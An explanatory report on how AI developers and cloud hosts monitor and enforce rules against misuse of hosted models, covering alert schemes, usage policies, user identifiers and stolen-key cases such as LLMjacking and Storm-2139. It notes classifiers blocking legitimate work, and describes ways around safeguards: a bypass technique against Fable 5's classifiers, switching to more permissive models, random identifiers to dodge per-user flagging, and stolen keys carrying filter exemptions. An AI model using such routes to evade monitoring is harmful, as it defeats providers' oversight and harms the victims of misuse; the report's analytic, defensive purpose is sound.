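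Anthropic also may not receive the alert on every route. According to Help Net Security, the cloud company operates the safeguards on Bedrock and Google, and the entire data flow stays in its environment. An alert without any text might still go to Anthropic, or it might stop at the cloud company. Turow did not distinguish between routes in the reported remarks.

It is also unclear what Anthropic would do with an alert. Metz wrote that the customer can decide how to respond. Anthropic runs the service on its own platform, so it has the technical ability to suspend an account there that keeps triggering alerts, whatever the customer reports. On Bedrock, it would need AWS to act.

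### When the customer is the suspect

One objection to both schemes is that the customer may be the one misusing the model. The flagged text stays under the control of the company whose account produced it, so a dishonest company could ignore the alert, or review the transcripts and report that it found nothing wrong. It could also learn from the alerts which behaviour the software flags, and adjust its next attempt.

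Most customers want misuse caught, as the provider does. If a bank employee uses Claude to write malware, or a thief uses the bank's access key, the bank is a victim and wants to know. Anthropic pointed out that enterprises have long monitored their own staff for insider risk and now want help monitoring AI agents as well. The bank's security team may also judge a flag better than Anthropic can. It can find out whether a colleague had scheduled a security test for that evening, which an Anthropic reviewer could not tell from the transcript. In some industries, rules restrict who may read the text, and the customer's reviewers are already cleared to do so.

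Having customers review the alerts is a good answer to misuse by insiders and thieves, at least in companies with enough staff to do it. Help Net Security warned security managers at regulated firms that they now had to staff the alert queue themselves. A large bank has a team for this, but a 20-person software company may have one engineer who doesn't read the alerts until Monday, so a thief with the company's key could misuse it all weekend.

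The reply doesn't work for a company set up to misuse the model. Anthropic's main protection against such a company is to keep it out of the scheme, so much depends on how well Anthropic checks applicants. *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* asks organisations to complete a form so that Anthropic can confirm their eligibility, and warns that completing it does not guarantee access. If Anthropic admits a dishonest company, the alert it receives may be the only sign of trouble, because Anthropic's staff can't read the transcripts. The scheme would be considerably weaker without that alert, so it matters whether Anthropic also receives it from Bedrock and Google.

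OpenAI relies less on the customer's honesty, because it can act on its own signal, but it cannot easily tell whether a flag is correct. When misuse is rare, most flags can be false alarms, as the earlier classifier example showed. Linking requests should reduce false alarms, but a security firm's legitimate work might still be flagged with the same category and severity as an attack. The Indian Express noted in August that OpenAI had said little about how it would handle false positives. A customer that disagrees with a decision can appeal by sharing the relevant text. A law firm that owes its clients confidentiality may be unable to do this, while a dishonest customer can choose the most innocent-looking extracts.

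Neither company has explained how its scheme would catch an attacker who uses several customers' accounts. Anthropic cited the need to compare accounts as a reason for storing data. If each customer's text is stored separately under separate keys, the software must either read several companies' text together or compare the signals it has extracted from each. Comparing signals would compromise confidentiality less but would miss connections that depend on the wording. And if each cloud keeps everything within its own environment, an attacker who splits ten requests between Bedrock and Google again has a probability of 0.24% on each.

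### What customers could use by December 2026

OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing in September, according to the Russian-language article *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). In late November only a small group of companies could use it, and OpenAI had announced no date for a wider launch. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, customers must set up storage they control and meet further technical requirements described in a separate guide.

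OpenAI had also promised a technical white paper for September, but does not appear to have published it by December. The Next Web observed in August that until the paper appears, nobody outside OpenAI can check that the system finds patterns across requests without any employee reading them. Instructions for customers don't allow outsiders to test this central claim either.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta for eligible customers on 23 November, directly from Anthropic and through Claude Platform on AWS, Bedrock and Google Cloud, with Microsoft Foundry to follow. Metz reported that Anthropic's software would run occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data. In September, Help Net Security had noted that Anthropic did not disclose how much past traffic its systems analyse together, which makes it hard to judge whether they would detect an attacker who works slowly. DeepLearning.AI's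 article, written shortly after the September announcement, said that neither company had published an independent audit of its design.

The temporary ZDR that Anthropic introduced on 1 September was still available in late November, and by then covered Fable 5.2 as well as the two earlier versions. Eligible customers may use it for internal business applications. The companies behind certain products built on Claude may also offer it to their eligible business customers, on terms agreed with Anthropic. Anthropic says that its usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to this traffic, and that it may withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse.

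Real-time classifiers of this kind screen requests one at a time. From September until they move to the new system, customers with temporary ZDR can therefore use Fable without the stored record that Anthropic called essential in August for detecting sophisticated attacks. Anthropic limited the risk by choosing which customers were eligible, and may have judged them unlikely to misuse the model. But someone can steal a trustworthy customer's key, and Anthropic gave stolen credentials as one of its reasons for storing the traffic.

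## Whose usage rules apply, and who enforces them?

Finding misuse achieves little unless some company has a rule against it and can enforce that rule. On a cloud platform, the developer's, the cloud provider's and the operator's rules can all apply to one request. The bunq customer who asked Finn to help word messages impersonating a bank would probably break all three sets of rules, but the three companies differ in what they can do about it.

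### Claude on Bedrock

AWS lists the Claude models on Bedrock as "sold by Anthropic", so a customer such as bunq has a contract with Anthropic as well as AWS. The main clause of the Anthropic contract, in the version of 18 August 2025, is that "Customer and its Users may only use the Services in compliance with these Terms", which include Anthropic's usage policy. "Users" covers the customer's own customers, and a business is responsible for all activity under its account. The scam messages would therefore put bunq in breach, although nobody at the bank wrote them.

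The terms require the customer to "cooperate with reasonable requests for information", including requests to verify its identity and its use of the model. Anthropic may suspend access if it reasonably believes that the customer or any of its users is violating the usage policy. It promises only reasonable efforts to give written notice, and accepts no liability for the customer's losses. If a victim of the scam sued Anthropic, bunq would have to defend the claim under these terms, and the usual cap on liability (12 months' fees) would not apply. A bank of bunq's size may have negotiated milder terms.

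AWS also applies a Responsible AI Policy to the models it offers, including other developers' models (AWS, 2025). The 13 January 2025 version bans intentional deception and attempts to bypass safety filters. Customers must explain their intended uses on request, and AWS may investigate violations. bunq could get similar questions from both companies, but only AWS could compare the answers with the bank's traffic.

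An operator has to follow both AWS's and Anthropic's policies, since AWS's permission does not excuse a breach of Anthropic's. AWS may not have to enforce Anthropic's policy. It has said only that it "might" look for breaches of a developer's policy, which leaves it free not to, though its private contract with Anthropic could be stricter.

The person writing the scam messages has an agreement with bunq and may never have seen either policy, so the bank has to pass the rules on. In June 2026, the operator Optro did this with a table of links to the policies of Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and AWS (*AI Acceptable Use Policies*, 2026). Readers can't tell which policy applies to a feature unless they know which model it uses. The table also used a name for Microsoft's rules that Microsoft had replaced in February 2025.

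### OpenAI's models on Azure

Microsoft applies its own Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct to OpenAI's models on Azure. Version 2.0, dated 1 April 2025, requires operators to look for fraud when people create accounts, put strong technical controls on inputs and outputs, and give users a way to report abuse. The code also bans some uses that may be legal, such as romantic chatbots, or simulating a politician's voice even with the politician's consent. Customers that Microsoft judges to have broken the code may lose access "at Microsoft's sole discretion".

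The code does not mention OpenAI's usage policies. It also does not give OpenAI a right to question or suspend a customer, as Anthropic has on Bedrock, although Microsoft's private contract with OpenAI might. Microsoft writes the rules, sees the traffic and can end the service, so it holds all the powers that are split in the bunq example, but OpenAI has to trust its judgement.

Microsoft expects operators to do some of the enforcement. Its *Overview of responsible AI practices for Azure OpenAI models* recommends that they identify people who frequently trigger the filters, consider blocking them, and offer an appeal where appropriate.

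### Which safeguards travel with the model

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests. This training changes the model's weights, so the refusals carry over to any host. Other safeguards are separate software or staff decisions, and some company has to provide them on each route to users.

| Safeguard | Claude, direct from Anthropic | Claude on Bedrock | OpenAI's models on Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
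| Trained refusals | Come with the model | Come with the model | Come with the model |
| Software that blocks requests | Anthropic's classifiers | Classifiers for Fable 5.1, inside AWS's service | Microsoft's filters |
| Who can demand an explanation | Anthropic | AWS and Anthropic | Microsoft |
| Who has the right to suspend a customer | Anthropic | AWS and Anthropic | Microsoft |
| Who has the technical ability to suspend | Anthropic | AWS | Microsoft |
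| Who can grant exceptions | Anthropic | Anthropic, for its own policy | Microsoft |

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 show how much can depend on software separate from the model. Anthropic's system card, its account of the models' abilities and risks, describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards, some of which are lifted in Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners. AWS (2026) described Mythos 5 as the same model without Fable's safety classifiers, so a host that switched off those classifiers in Fable 5 would in effect be offering Mythos 5.

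The classifiers do run on Bedrock. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, they block "dual-use" requests in cybersecurity and the life sciences, which could serve legitimate or harmful ends. The customer's software receives a refusal and the category of restriction. AWS warns that refusals are materially more common than with earlier Claude models and advises customers to design their software with refusals in mind.

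In June 2026, when a safeguard blocked a request to Fable 5, Anthropic could automatically retry it with the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, but only on its own API and on Claude Platform on AWS. Bedrock customers had to arrange the retry themselves. This was less convenient but didn't weaken the safeguard, because Fable 5 didn't answer the blocked request on any of these routes.

Classifiers also need updating as people find ways around them. A report that Anthropic called "the Amazon report" described one such technique for Fable 5, and Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. A new classifier can be ready sooner than new trained refusals, which require changing the model itself, but it protects customers on a cloud only once the cloud's copy of the service includes it.

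### Who can get weaker safeguards

Both kinds of automatic refusal can block legitimate work. AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* cites as examples police analysts reviewing threats and healthcare providers processing notes from crisis interventions. According to AWS, some of a developer's restrictions are absolute, but the developer may lift others through an approval process.

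AWS also suggests that customers test several models and measure how often each refuses. A police department whose request Claude refuses might find another Bedrock model that will do the work. AWS tells customers to check each developer's policy first, but a customer with bad intentions could run the same tests and ignore the policies. A strict safeguard on one model does little to stop misuse if a more permissive model on the same platform is good enough for the task.

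On Azure, every customer can adjust how severe content must be before Microsoft's filters, now called Guardrails, block it. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn the filters partly or fully off. Under Microsoft's undated limited-access rules, only customers that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme can apply. Microsoft's *How to Disable Content Filter in Azure OpenAI Resource* (2024) pointed government customers to a separate application form.

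Microsoft turns some applicants down. In *Modified Content Filtering form rejected*, nonplasmic (2025) complained that the filters were too strict and that Microsoft had refused a request to remove them. One complaint can't show how selective Microsoft is, and its rules don't state how many applicants it approves.

A customer can apply to Microsoft for weaker filters and for an exemption from abuse monitoring. If it grants both, the main remaining safeguards are the model's own refusals and whatever automated review still runs. Either approval can also relax the code of conduct, which otherwise bans identifying people by their faces or voices.

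Microsoft's rules for these approvals do not include consulting or informing OpenAI. The companies may have a private arrangement, but a customer could apparently use an OpenAI model with the filters off without OpenAI knowing who the customer was. Microsoft's approval does not remove the refusals that OpenAI trained into the model, so OpenAI can still influence how it responds.

Anthropic keeps more of these decisions for itself. It chooses who can use Mythos 5, and in August 2026 it was planning "trusted access pathways" for biologists. Requests to Fable 5 about virology, toxicology or molecular design then went to the weaker Opus 5, so Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research.

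For security testing, Anthropic lets some outside organisations use models with reduced safeguards before release. In August, after incidents in testers' own environments, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had asked all of these organisations to commit to a set of best practices. Anthropic knows who has this access, but it relies on the testers to contain what the model does.

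### Faults that affect only some routes

Safeguards can also differ because of bugs. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises Anthropic's account of a bug that weakened one of Fable 5's defences against distillation (training another model on a stronger model's output). Fable often writes short passages between the steps of a task, and these can help the other model learn how Fable works. A smaller Claude model therefore paraphrases many of the passages more briefly before the customer sees them. For a few days after launch, the bug made this less effective on one "deployment surface".

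ai.rud.is does not name the surface, which could have been a cloud or one of Anthropic's own products. The bug is therefore evidence that the same model can have different protection on different routes, but not that clouds are the weaker ones. Its practical effect is also uncertain. Anthropic counted a distillation attack as successful only if it collected about 10,000 transcripts or more and produced a real improvement in high-risk abilities. An automated attacker might collect that many in a few days, but Anthropic did not consider the defence highly robust even when it worked.

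A much longer failure occurred on a route that Anthropic controlled. Anthropic pays outside contractors to rate its models' answers for training. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biology classifiers did not run on this traffic, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported. About 50,000 people had access, and only the contracting firms had vetted them. The setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the logging of their flags, so there is no record of what the classifiers would have caught.

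Anthropic later used another Claude model to search the transcripts it had kept. The search flagged 62 conversations outside deliberate safety testing, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. But the classifiers had been off for eleven months on a service where Anthropic could have checked them at any time. On Bedrock, Anthropic would presumably learn of a similar fault only if AWS reported it, or if Anthropic or a customer noticed the service answering requests it should block.

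Some checks apply only to the developer's own products. Anthropic uses hashes (digital fingerprints that identify copies of a file) to compare images uploaded to its own products with databases of known child sexual abuse material. It does not describe doing this for images sent through clouds, where the host would have to run its own check.

### What the enforcement figures cover

Anthropic (2026) reported banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11% of those appealed. In the previous six months, it received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, or about 3%. The increase may mean that Anthropic banned more people by mistake, or that its reviewers became more willing to reverse a ban. Both rates cover only people who appealed, and many wrongly banned users may not have done so.

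Anthropic does not break these figures down by route. Most of the banned accounts probably belong to people who deal with Anthropic directly, because a company can use Claude through Bedrock without an Anthropic account. The number of banned accounts would also be a poor way to compare routes, because suspending one corporate account like bunq's can cut off millions of people.

Anthropic's other figures also mainly cover its own services. It made 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation cases in the first half of 2026, but its description of the detection behind them covers only first-party services. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only services that fall under that law, which Anthropic identifies as certain features of Claude.ai.

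None of these totals shows how often AWS, Google or Microsoft warned or suspended a customer for misusing Claude. A low number would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that business customers behave well or that the clouds miss most misuse.

In September, Anthropic (2026) described cases of misuse involving its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models from December 2025 to August 2026, which give some idea of what a cloud provider might need to detect. AWS stores no traffic from Opus 4.8 on Bedrock, so it would have to detect similar misuse there as the requests came in.

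## What does the developer know about the users of a downstream app?

Operators are responsible for what their users do, but they usually don't have to tell the developer who those users are. A homework app might have a million users and send all their requests with one API key, so the developer sees a single customer with a lot of traffic. Microsoft warns security staff that requests to a model usually come from an application, which makes it hard to identify the user.

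OpenAI and Anthropic encourage operators to include a user-specific code with every request. In 2026 neither company made this a general requirement, and both relied on operators to send accurate codes.

### One key for a million people

A shared key makes misuse harder to find. Suppose each of the homework app's million users sends ten requests a day, and the developer's classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand. The classifier will raise about 10,000 false alarms a day. If one user sends 100 malicious requests in a day and the classifier catches 90, the day's total number of flags rises by less than 1%, which is less than it typically varies by chance.

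The same user would be easy to spot if the developer could sort the flags by person, because they would cause 90 flags in a day, while an ordinary user would cause a false alarm about once every 100 days.

A shared key also makes it harder to choose a penalty. As with bunq, suspending the whole account cuts off every other user, while leaving it active lets the abuser continue. If the developer blocks only the malicious requests, the abuser can keep rewording them until one gets through.

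OpenAI warns the operator first. According to a 23 November 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an organisation whose requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach a high risk level gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model.

A week may be too short for a small operator to fix a violation. In *API Policy Violation Warning*, a post on OpenAI's forum, the owner of an app with thousands of users asked for advice after OpenAI warned them about the app's account. OpenAI had noticed the problem, but the owner still had to find the people responsible. The owner hadn't screened every message because screening slowed the app down, and thought a fix might take more than 14 days. The post is unverified and doesn't show how common such warnings are.

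### Codes for individual users

OpenAI calls its code a safety identifier. It is a string of characters that the operator chooses for each user and sends with that user's requests. OpenAI advises operators to make the string by hashing the user's email address or username. A hash function always gives the same output for the same input and is impractical to reverse, so OpenAI can count the flags for each string without receiving a name.

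Hashing an email address may not hide it, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash them all and look for matches, unless the operator mixes in a secret value first. For people who haven't logged in, OpenAI's *Safety best practices* (August 2026 copy) suggests sending a session ID instead, but a person who starts a new session may then look like a new user.

Sending user identifiers is voluntary, but operators that send them can expect narrower penalties. If OpenAI is highly confident that a user has broken its rules, it blocks that identifier and leaves the rest of the app running. In November 2026 it said it might do this for risky biological or chemical activity. For cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* (25 November 2026 copy) states that OpenAI may temporarily suspend the entire organisation if an operator sends no identifiers. If the operator does send them, OpenAI may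 suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings.

Anthropic makes no such explicit threat. As of June 2026, its *API Safeguards Tools* leaves operators to decide whether to pass on user IDs, and says that doing so lets Anthropic pinpoint violations more precisely.

Anthropic has also been testing a more detailed system in which operators register a profile for each customer. According to Anthropic's *Create User Profile* (2 December 2026 copy), a profile can represent an individual user of an app or a company to which the operator resells Claude. It can include a country, a hashed email address and the customer's signup date, but these details are all optional. *User Profiles*, also from Anthropic, adds that the company does not verify them.

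An operator could therefore make up user identifiers. If it sent a new random string with every request, no user would collect enough flags to stand out. OpenAI's guides to its safety and cybersecurity checks don't describe any way to confirm that an identifier belongs to a real person, although OpenAI could presumably notice an app whose users never came back.

A dishonest operator could also protect a user whom OpenAI had caught. OpenAI tells operators to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, but relies on them to do it. It also says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so an operator that thinks OpenAI has made a mistake might give the user a new identifier. A dishonest operator could do the same for a guilty user who pays well, though OpenAI can still cut off the whole organisation for repeated violations.

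Even when an app reports user identifiers honestly, they normally work only within that app. If two apps give the same person different codes, the developer can't tell that someone blocked on one has moved to the other. If both apps hashed the same email address in the same way, the codes would match, but the developer could then also track innocent people between apps.

Anthropic checks some app users itself. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, security professionals who want fewer restrictions can apply through an app that supports the programme. The app gives them a link, and they sign in to Anthropic's Verification Portal with their own Anthropic account, so Anthropic doesn't have to rely on the app's description of them. But only people who want extra access have a reason to apply, so the programme doesn't help identify people who misuse the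 ordinary service.

### Gateways and aggregators

A model gateway passes requests from many apps to many models. Some gateways are also aggregators, which sell access to several developers' models under one account. Aggregators save operators from setting up a separate connection to each developer, but they put another company between the app and the model.

When an app sends a request to Claude on Bedrock through a gateway's AWS account, AWS's customer is the gateway, and Anthropic is even further removed from the app's users than AWS is. If AWS finds misuse, the gateway has to work out which app sent the request, and the app has to work out which user wrote it.

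OpenRouter, one such aggregator, sends a hashed user identity when a model's provider requires one, according to its *User Tracking* (27 November 2026 copy). If the operator has supplied a code for the user, OpenRouter includes it in the hash. If not, all of that operator's users share one identity, and one person's misuse can lead the provider to block the operator's whole account. The provider can therefore tell OpenRouter's customers apart, but the hash doesn't give the provider their names.

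Organisations can register their users with OpenRouter, but registration accepts only a code for each user, so OpenRouter can't use it to verify who they are. Deactivating a registered user doesn't block their requests, so an operator that wants to block someone has to do it in its own app.

Vercel, a web hosting company, runs a similar service. In *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, updated on 8 September 2026, Vercel says it will forward an operator's code with requests to OpenAI's models, including on Azure and Bedrock, and to Claude, including on Bedrock and Google Cloud. On Bedrock, however, the code goes to AWS, so Anthropic would see it only if AWS passed it on.

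A gateway can also change which company appears to have sent a request. In an August 2026 forum post, *AI Gateway*, a Vercel customer said it had supplied its own OpenAI key, so its requests should have gone through its own OpenAI account. When an identifier was longer than 64 characters, OpenAI rejected the request, and Vercel's system successfully resent it with Vercel's credentials. OpenAI would therefore have seen Vercel as the customer.

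The Vercel customer found the fault by comparing Vercel's records of individual requests, which show whose key each used and what it cost. The guide Vercel updated in September gives a 64-character limit and says the gateway shortens anything longer in one request format.

The table compares the codes on five routes.

| Route | Code for the user | Must the operator send it? | What may happen without it | Date |
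|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct from OpenAI | Safety identifier | No, but OpenAI recommends it | The whole organisation loses access | 23 and 25 November 2026 |
| Direct from Anthropic | User ID | No | Anthropic traces misuse less precisely | June 2026 |
| OpenAI's models on Azure | User ID and IP address | No | The customer's security alerts don't identify the user | June 2026 |
| Through OpenRouter | User code | No | One user's misuse affects the operator's whole account | 27 November 2026 |
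| Through Vercel | Safety identifier | No | The developer acts against all the operator's traffic | 8 September 2026 |

Microsoft requires operators on Azure to look for fraud in new accounts. OpenAI only advises operators to make users log in, and says that asking for a credit card or ID card reduces the risk further.

### The FoloToy teddy bear

User codes don't help when the app itself is the problem. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, published tests of four children's toys. One was Kumma, a talking teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy that used OpenAI's technology. According to *When an AI Teddy Bear Crosses the Line*, a summary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the bear told researchers where to find knives, pills and matches. The news agency AFP reported that the bear also explained sex positions and asked about the user's preferences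 when the researchers brought up "kink".

An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to NPR (2025) that the company had suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies. The exact date is unclear because NPR's article of 20 November put the suspension "earlier this week", but PIRG reported on 14 November that OpenAI had told it about the suspension.

FoloToy also stopped selling the bear for a time, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025). AFP later found a statement on FoloToy's website that Kumma used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. OpenAI had withdrawn from the product, but FoloToy could replace OpenAI's model with another company's. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the PIRG report, called the removal of one product "far from a systemic fix".

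An outside group exposed the problem, although OpenAI was technically able to screen the bear's conversations. OpenAI told Fox Business (*Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*) that it monitors and enforces its child safety rules for every developer using its API. It may have had concerns about FoloToy before the report, but it gave no sign of this publicly.

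The answers from FoloToy's bear would have been hard to judge without knowing who was listening. An explanation of sex positions might be acceptable in an app for adults, and a classifier given only the text could fail to detect that the listener was a child. FoloToy's instructions to the model may have mentioned a toy, which would have strongly suggested that the listener was a child. FoloToy knew who the bear was for and could have run PIRG's tests before selling it.

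Suspending the whole account made sense here because the problem was the bear itself, not misuse by PIRG's researchers. Blocking one user's identifier would have left children using the same bear.

### When the employer knows the user

A company that builds an internal tool usually knows who uses it, because its employees log in. Cloud providers let the company attach this information to each request. On Azure, it can include an employee's Microsoft login ID and IP address, so that its own security analysts can see who triggered an alert. These fields were optional in June 2026, and Microsoft warned that a request still succeeds if the company misspells a field's name. A company could therefore think it was identifying its staff and discover the mistake only during an investigation.

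AWS also lets companies label individual requests. *Amazon Bedrock expands support for request-level usage attribution* (2026) presents this mainly as a way to track spending across an organisation. The labels could also help an employer trace misuse, but AWS does not describe them as a way for developers to identify employees.

The employer may have good reason to withhold names, because a flag may be a false alarm and sending a software supplier an employee's name along with a suspicion of cybercrime could do real harm. The developer often doesn't need the name, since the employer can suspend the person's log-in. But the developer does need an honest answer about whether someone investigated and what they found. This matters even more where the employer also holds the monitoring records, because the developer then can't check the answer against the text.

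### Should operators do the monitoring?

Operators often understand their users better than a developer can. A hospital that runs an app may know that a question about lethal doses came from a nurse on duty, while the developer sees only the question. The hospital can also meet its duty of confidentiality more easily if fewer companies read the conversations.

Companies have given operators some help with this. *Introducing Risks & safety monitoring feature in Azure OpenAI Service* (Qiyang, 2024) describes a Microsoft dashboard that shows which users may be abusive. OpenAI offers a free moderation tool, but screening still adds a delay, and the owner of the app on OpenAI's forum had left some messages unscreened because of it.

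Small operators may not have kept the prompts they need to investigate abuse. AWS's *Designing trust and safety into Amazon Bedrock powered applications* asks customers to acknowledge an abuse report within 24 hours, investigate it and explain what they found. The abuse report includes a small sample of prompt IDs. But Bedrock's logging is off by default, and AWS stores no traffic from some models. Unless the operator turned on logging or its app saved the conversations, it may be unable to read the prompts those IDs refer to.

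Operators, like hosts, lose revenue when they ban a customer, and they face no penalty for ignoring an abusive one unless the developer or cloud notices. OpenAI's threat to suspend a whole organisation gives operators a strong reason to act, but only if OpenAI's monitoring makes the threat credible. Operators are therefore better placed to identify and deal with individual users than to replace the developer's or cloud's monitoring. In a case like FoloToy's, somebody outside the company has to notice that its product is unsafe.

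## What happens when a customer's cloud credentials are stolen?

An operator can take responsibility for its users only while nobody else has its credentials, because credentials such as API keys and cloud logins identify the account, not the person using it.

Suppose a thief steals the key that a regional insurer uses to access Claude through Amazon Bedrock. To AWS, the thief's requests look like valid requests from a paying customer. Anthropic can see, at most, that the insurer's usage has gone up. The insurer may not notice anything until it checks its usage figures or gets the bill, which includes charges for the thief's use. If AWS detects misuse, it warns the insurer.

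Stricter customer verification wouldn't help, because the insurer is a real company and would pass. The thief also benefits from any exceptions the customer has obtained. If Microsoft has let an Azure customer turn off its content filters and human review, that customer's key is worth more to a criminal than an ordinary key.

Comparing the thief's requests with the insurer's normal use may still expose the theft, which is one reason Anthropic gave for storing traffic.

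### Sysdig's estimate of $46,000 a day

In May 2024 the security company Sysdig described an attack in which thieves used stolen cloud credentials to try to reach Claude on Bedrock. Sysdig called this "LLMjacking", after large language models (LLMs). The thieves' software covered ten services, including Bedrock, Azure, Google's Vertex AI and the services that OpenAI and Anthropic sell directly. Sysdig believed the thieves intended to sell the access while the account's owner paid for it.

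Sysdig estimated that, in the worst case, a thief using stolen cloud credentials to run AI models could cost the victim over $46,000 a day. Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text. Claude 2 on AWS's Bedrock service cost $0.008 per thousand tokens in a prompt and $0.024 per thousand in an answer, and Sysdig used the midpoint, $0.016. Bedrock's initial quota for the model was 500,000 tokens a minute, so a thief using all of it would cost the victim $8 a minute, or $11,520 a day. Sysdig assumed that the thief did this in four AWS regions at once, which brought the total to $46,080.

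The midpoint is right only if prompts and answers contain equal numbers of tokens. In a long chat, prompts can be much longer than answers because they include the earlier turns. If three quarters of the tokens were in prompts, the total would be $34,560. The thief would also need enough buyers to keep four regions busy for 24 hours, and would have to go unnoticed all that time. But newer models can cost more. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (September 2024) raised the estimate to over $100,000 a day for a model such as Claude 3 Opus.

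The thefts that Sysdig later monitored were much less steady. It recorded more than 85,000 requests to Bedrock over several months, usually hundreds a day, but 61,000 of them came within three hours on 11 July 2024, or nearly six a second. A customer that checked its costs once a day might not have noticed the burst until it was over.

About 95% of the prompts Sysdig analysed were for role-playing, most of it adult. One user was at a university in Russia, where Amazon restricts its services, and wanted help with a student project. A classifier for cyberattacks would have nothing to flag in the student's prompts, so the only signs of theft might be the extra cost and an unfamiliar location.

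### How common it was in 2026

Pillar Security set up decoy AI systems to attract attackers. Its report, *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026), describes 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. Cohen and Fogel traced part of the activity to an online marketplace that resold access to more than 30 providers' models without permission, at discounts of 40% to 60%. The marketplace was still operating when they published the report on 28 January.

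This is good evidence that people were searching on a large scale for AI systems to exploit, but it doesn't show how many cloud credentials were stolen. The attackers mainly looked for systems that required no credentials, such as models companies ran on their own servers. By late January, 60% of the attack traffic came from a separate campaign that seemed aimed at getting into companies' internal networks, so many of the 35,000 sessions may have been unrelated to resale. Attacks on decoys also don't show how many real companies lost money.

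Some of the targets were customer service chatbots that anyone could use without a login or a limit on requests. If such a chatbot runs on a hosted model, an outsider can run up the operator's bill without stealing its key. The developer or cloud would see the requests coming from the operator's own software.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) has better evidence of what thieves do with customers' keys. Associates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, stole AI keys from companies that sell business software. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and broke into a French retail chain. Another group stole an AI company's keys for several providers' models and used them while continuing to attack that company, so the company was probably paying for part of the attack.

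In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks using only stolen keys. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the activist had broken into at least 14. The activist's requests were mixed in with those of the keys' owners, so an owner would have seen its ordinary traffic plus some extra use.

Anthropic says thieves took the keys from its customers' systems and did not break into Anthropic's. It selected these cases because they were notable, and gives no total for stolen keys or the resulting bills. Its detailed account of the thieves' work suggests that most of it came through routes where Anthropic can read the text. Similar thefts on Bedrock would show up in AWS's traffic, so AWS would have to find them.

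### Storm-2139

Microsoft has given the fullest public account of credential theft from a cloud platform's customers. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the company discovered in late July 2024 that people were using customers' API keys for its Azure OpenAI Service to produce prohibited content. It concluded that the keys had been stolen from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. It alleged that the group had made thousands of harmful images with OpenAI's image generator, DALL·E.

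Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (Microsoft, 2025) divides its members into creators, who wrote the software; providers, who adapted it and supplied it to others, often at several price levels; and users, who made images with it. Many of the images were sexual and showed celebrities who had not consented. The software forwarded users' requests to Azure with the stolen keys, so the requests appeared to come from the keys' owners.

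Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024. The judge let Microsoft seize a website that the company considered essential to the scheme, according to filings that became public on 10 January 2025 (reported in Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024)). Members of the group began blaming one another, and some apparently emailed Microsoft's lawyers. Microsoft published one anonymous email that described a service with more than 3,500 users and suggested that the thieves might have taken millions of dollars' worth of Azure use, but neither figure has been confirmed.

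On 27 February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It alleged that Yadegarnia controlled the image-making program and that the other three had versions of the forwarding software. Yuen's version used Google's cloud with apparently stolen Google keys, and the versions linked to Krysiak and Tấn worked with Azure and several other companies' AI services. Microsoft found the case on its own platform, but it also involved competitors, whose customers may have been paying for the misuse too.

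Microsoft sued under laws against hacking, copyright and trademark violations, and racketeering, and asked for damages and a court order to stop the defendants. It had also identified two people in the United States, one in Illinois and one in Florida, but did not name them because they might face criminal investigation. It dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois but kept the right to sue again, and said it was preparing to refer members of the group to law enforcement.

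The lawsuit disrupted the group, but there is little sign that anyone has been punished. A July 2026 copy of Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* mentions the seizure of the group's domains but no arrest or judgment. It reports arrests and prison sentences in other cases, so Microsoft would probably have mentioned them here if it knew of any. Three of the four named defendants appear to live in Iran, Hong Kong and Vietnam, where a US court's judgment may be hard to enforce.

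### Who noticed first

| Case | Who noticed first | How long access lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Claude on Bedrock, reported May 2024 | An outside researcher, Sysdig | Not reported |
| Storm-2139, found July 2024 | The cloud, Microsoft | Start unknown; Microsoft sued almost five months after finding it |
| Operation Bizarre Bazaar, 2025–26 | Outside researchers, Cohen and Fogel, using decoys | Marketplace still open when they published |
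| ShinyHunters associates, 2025–26 | Not stated; Anthropic reported it | About three weeks for one key |
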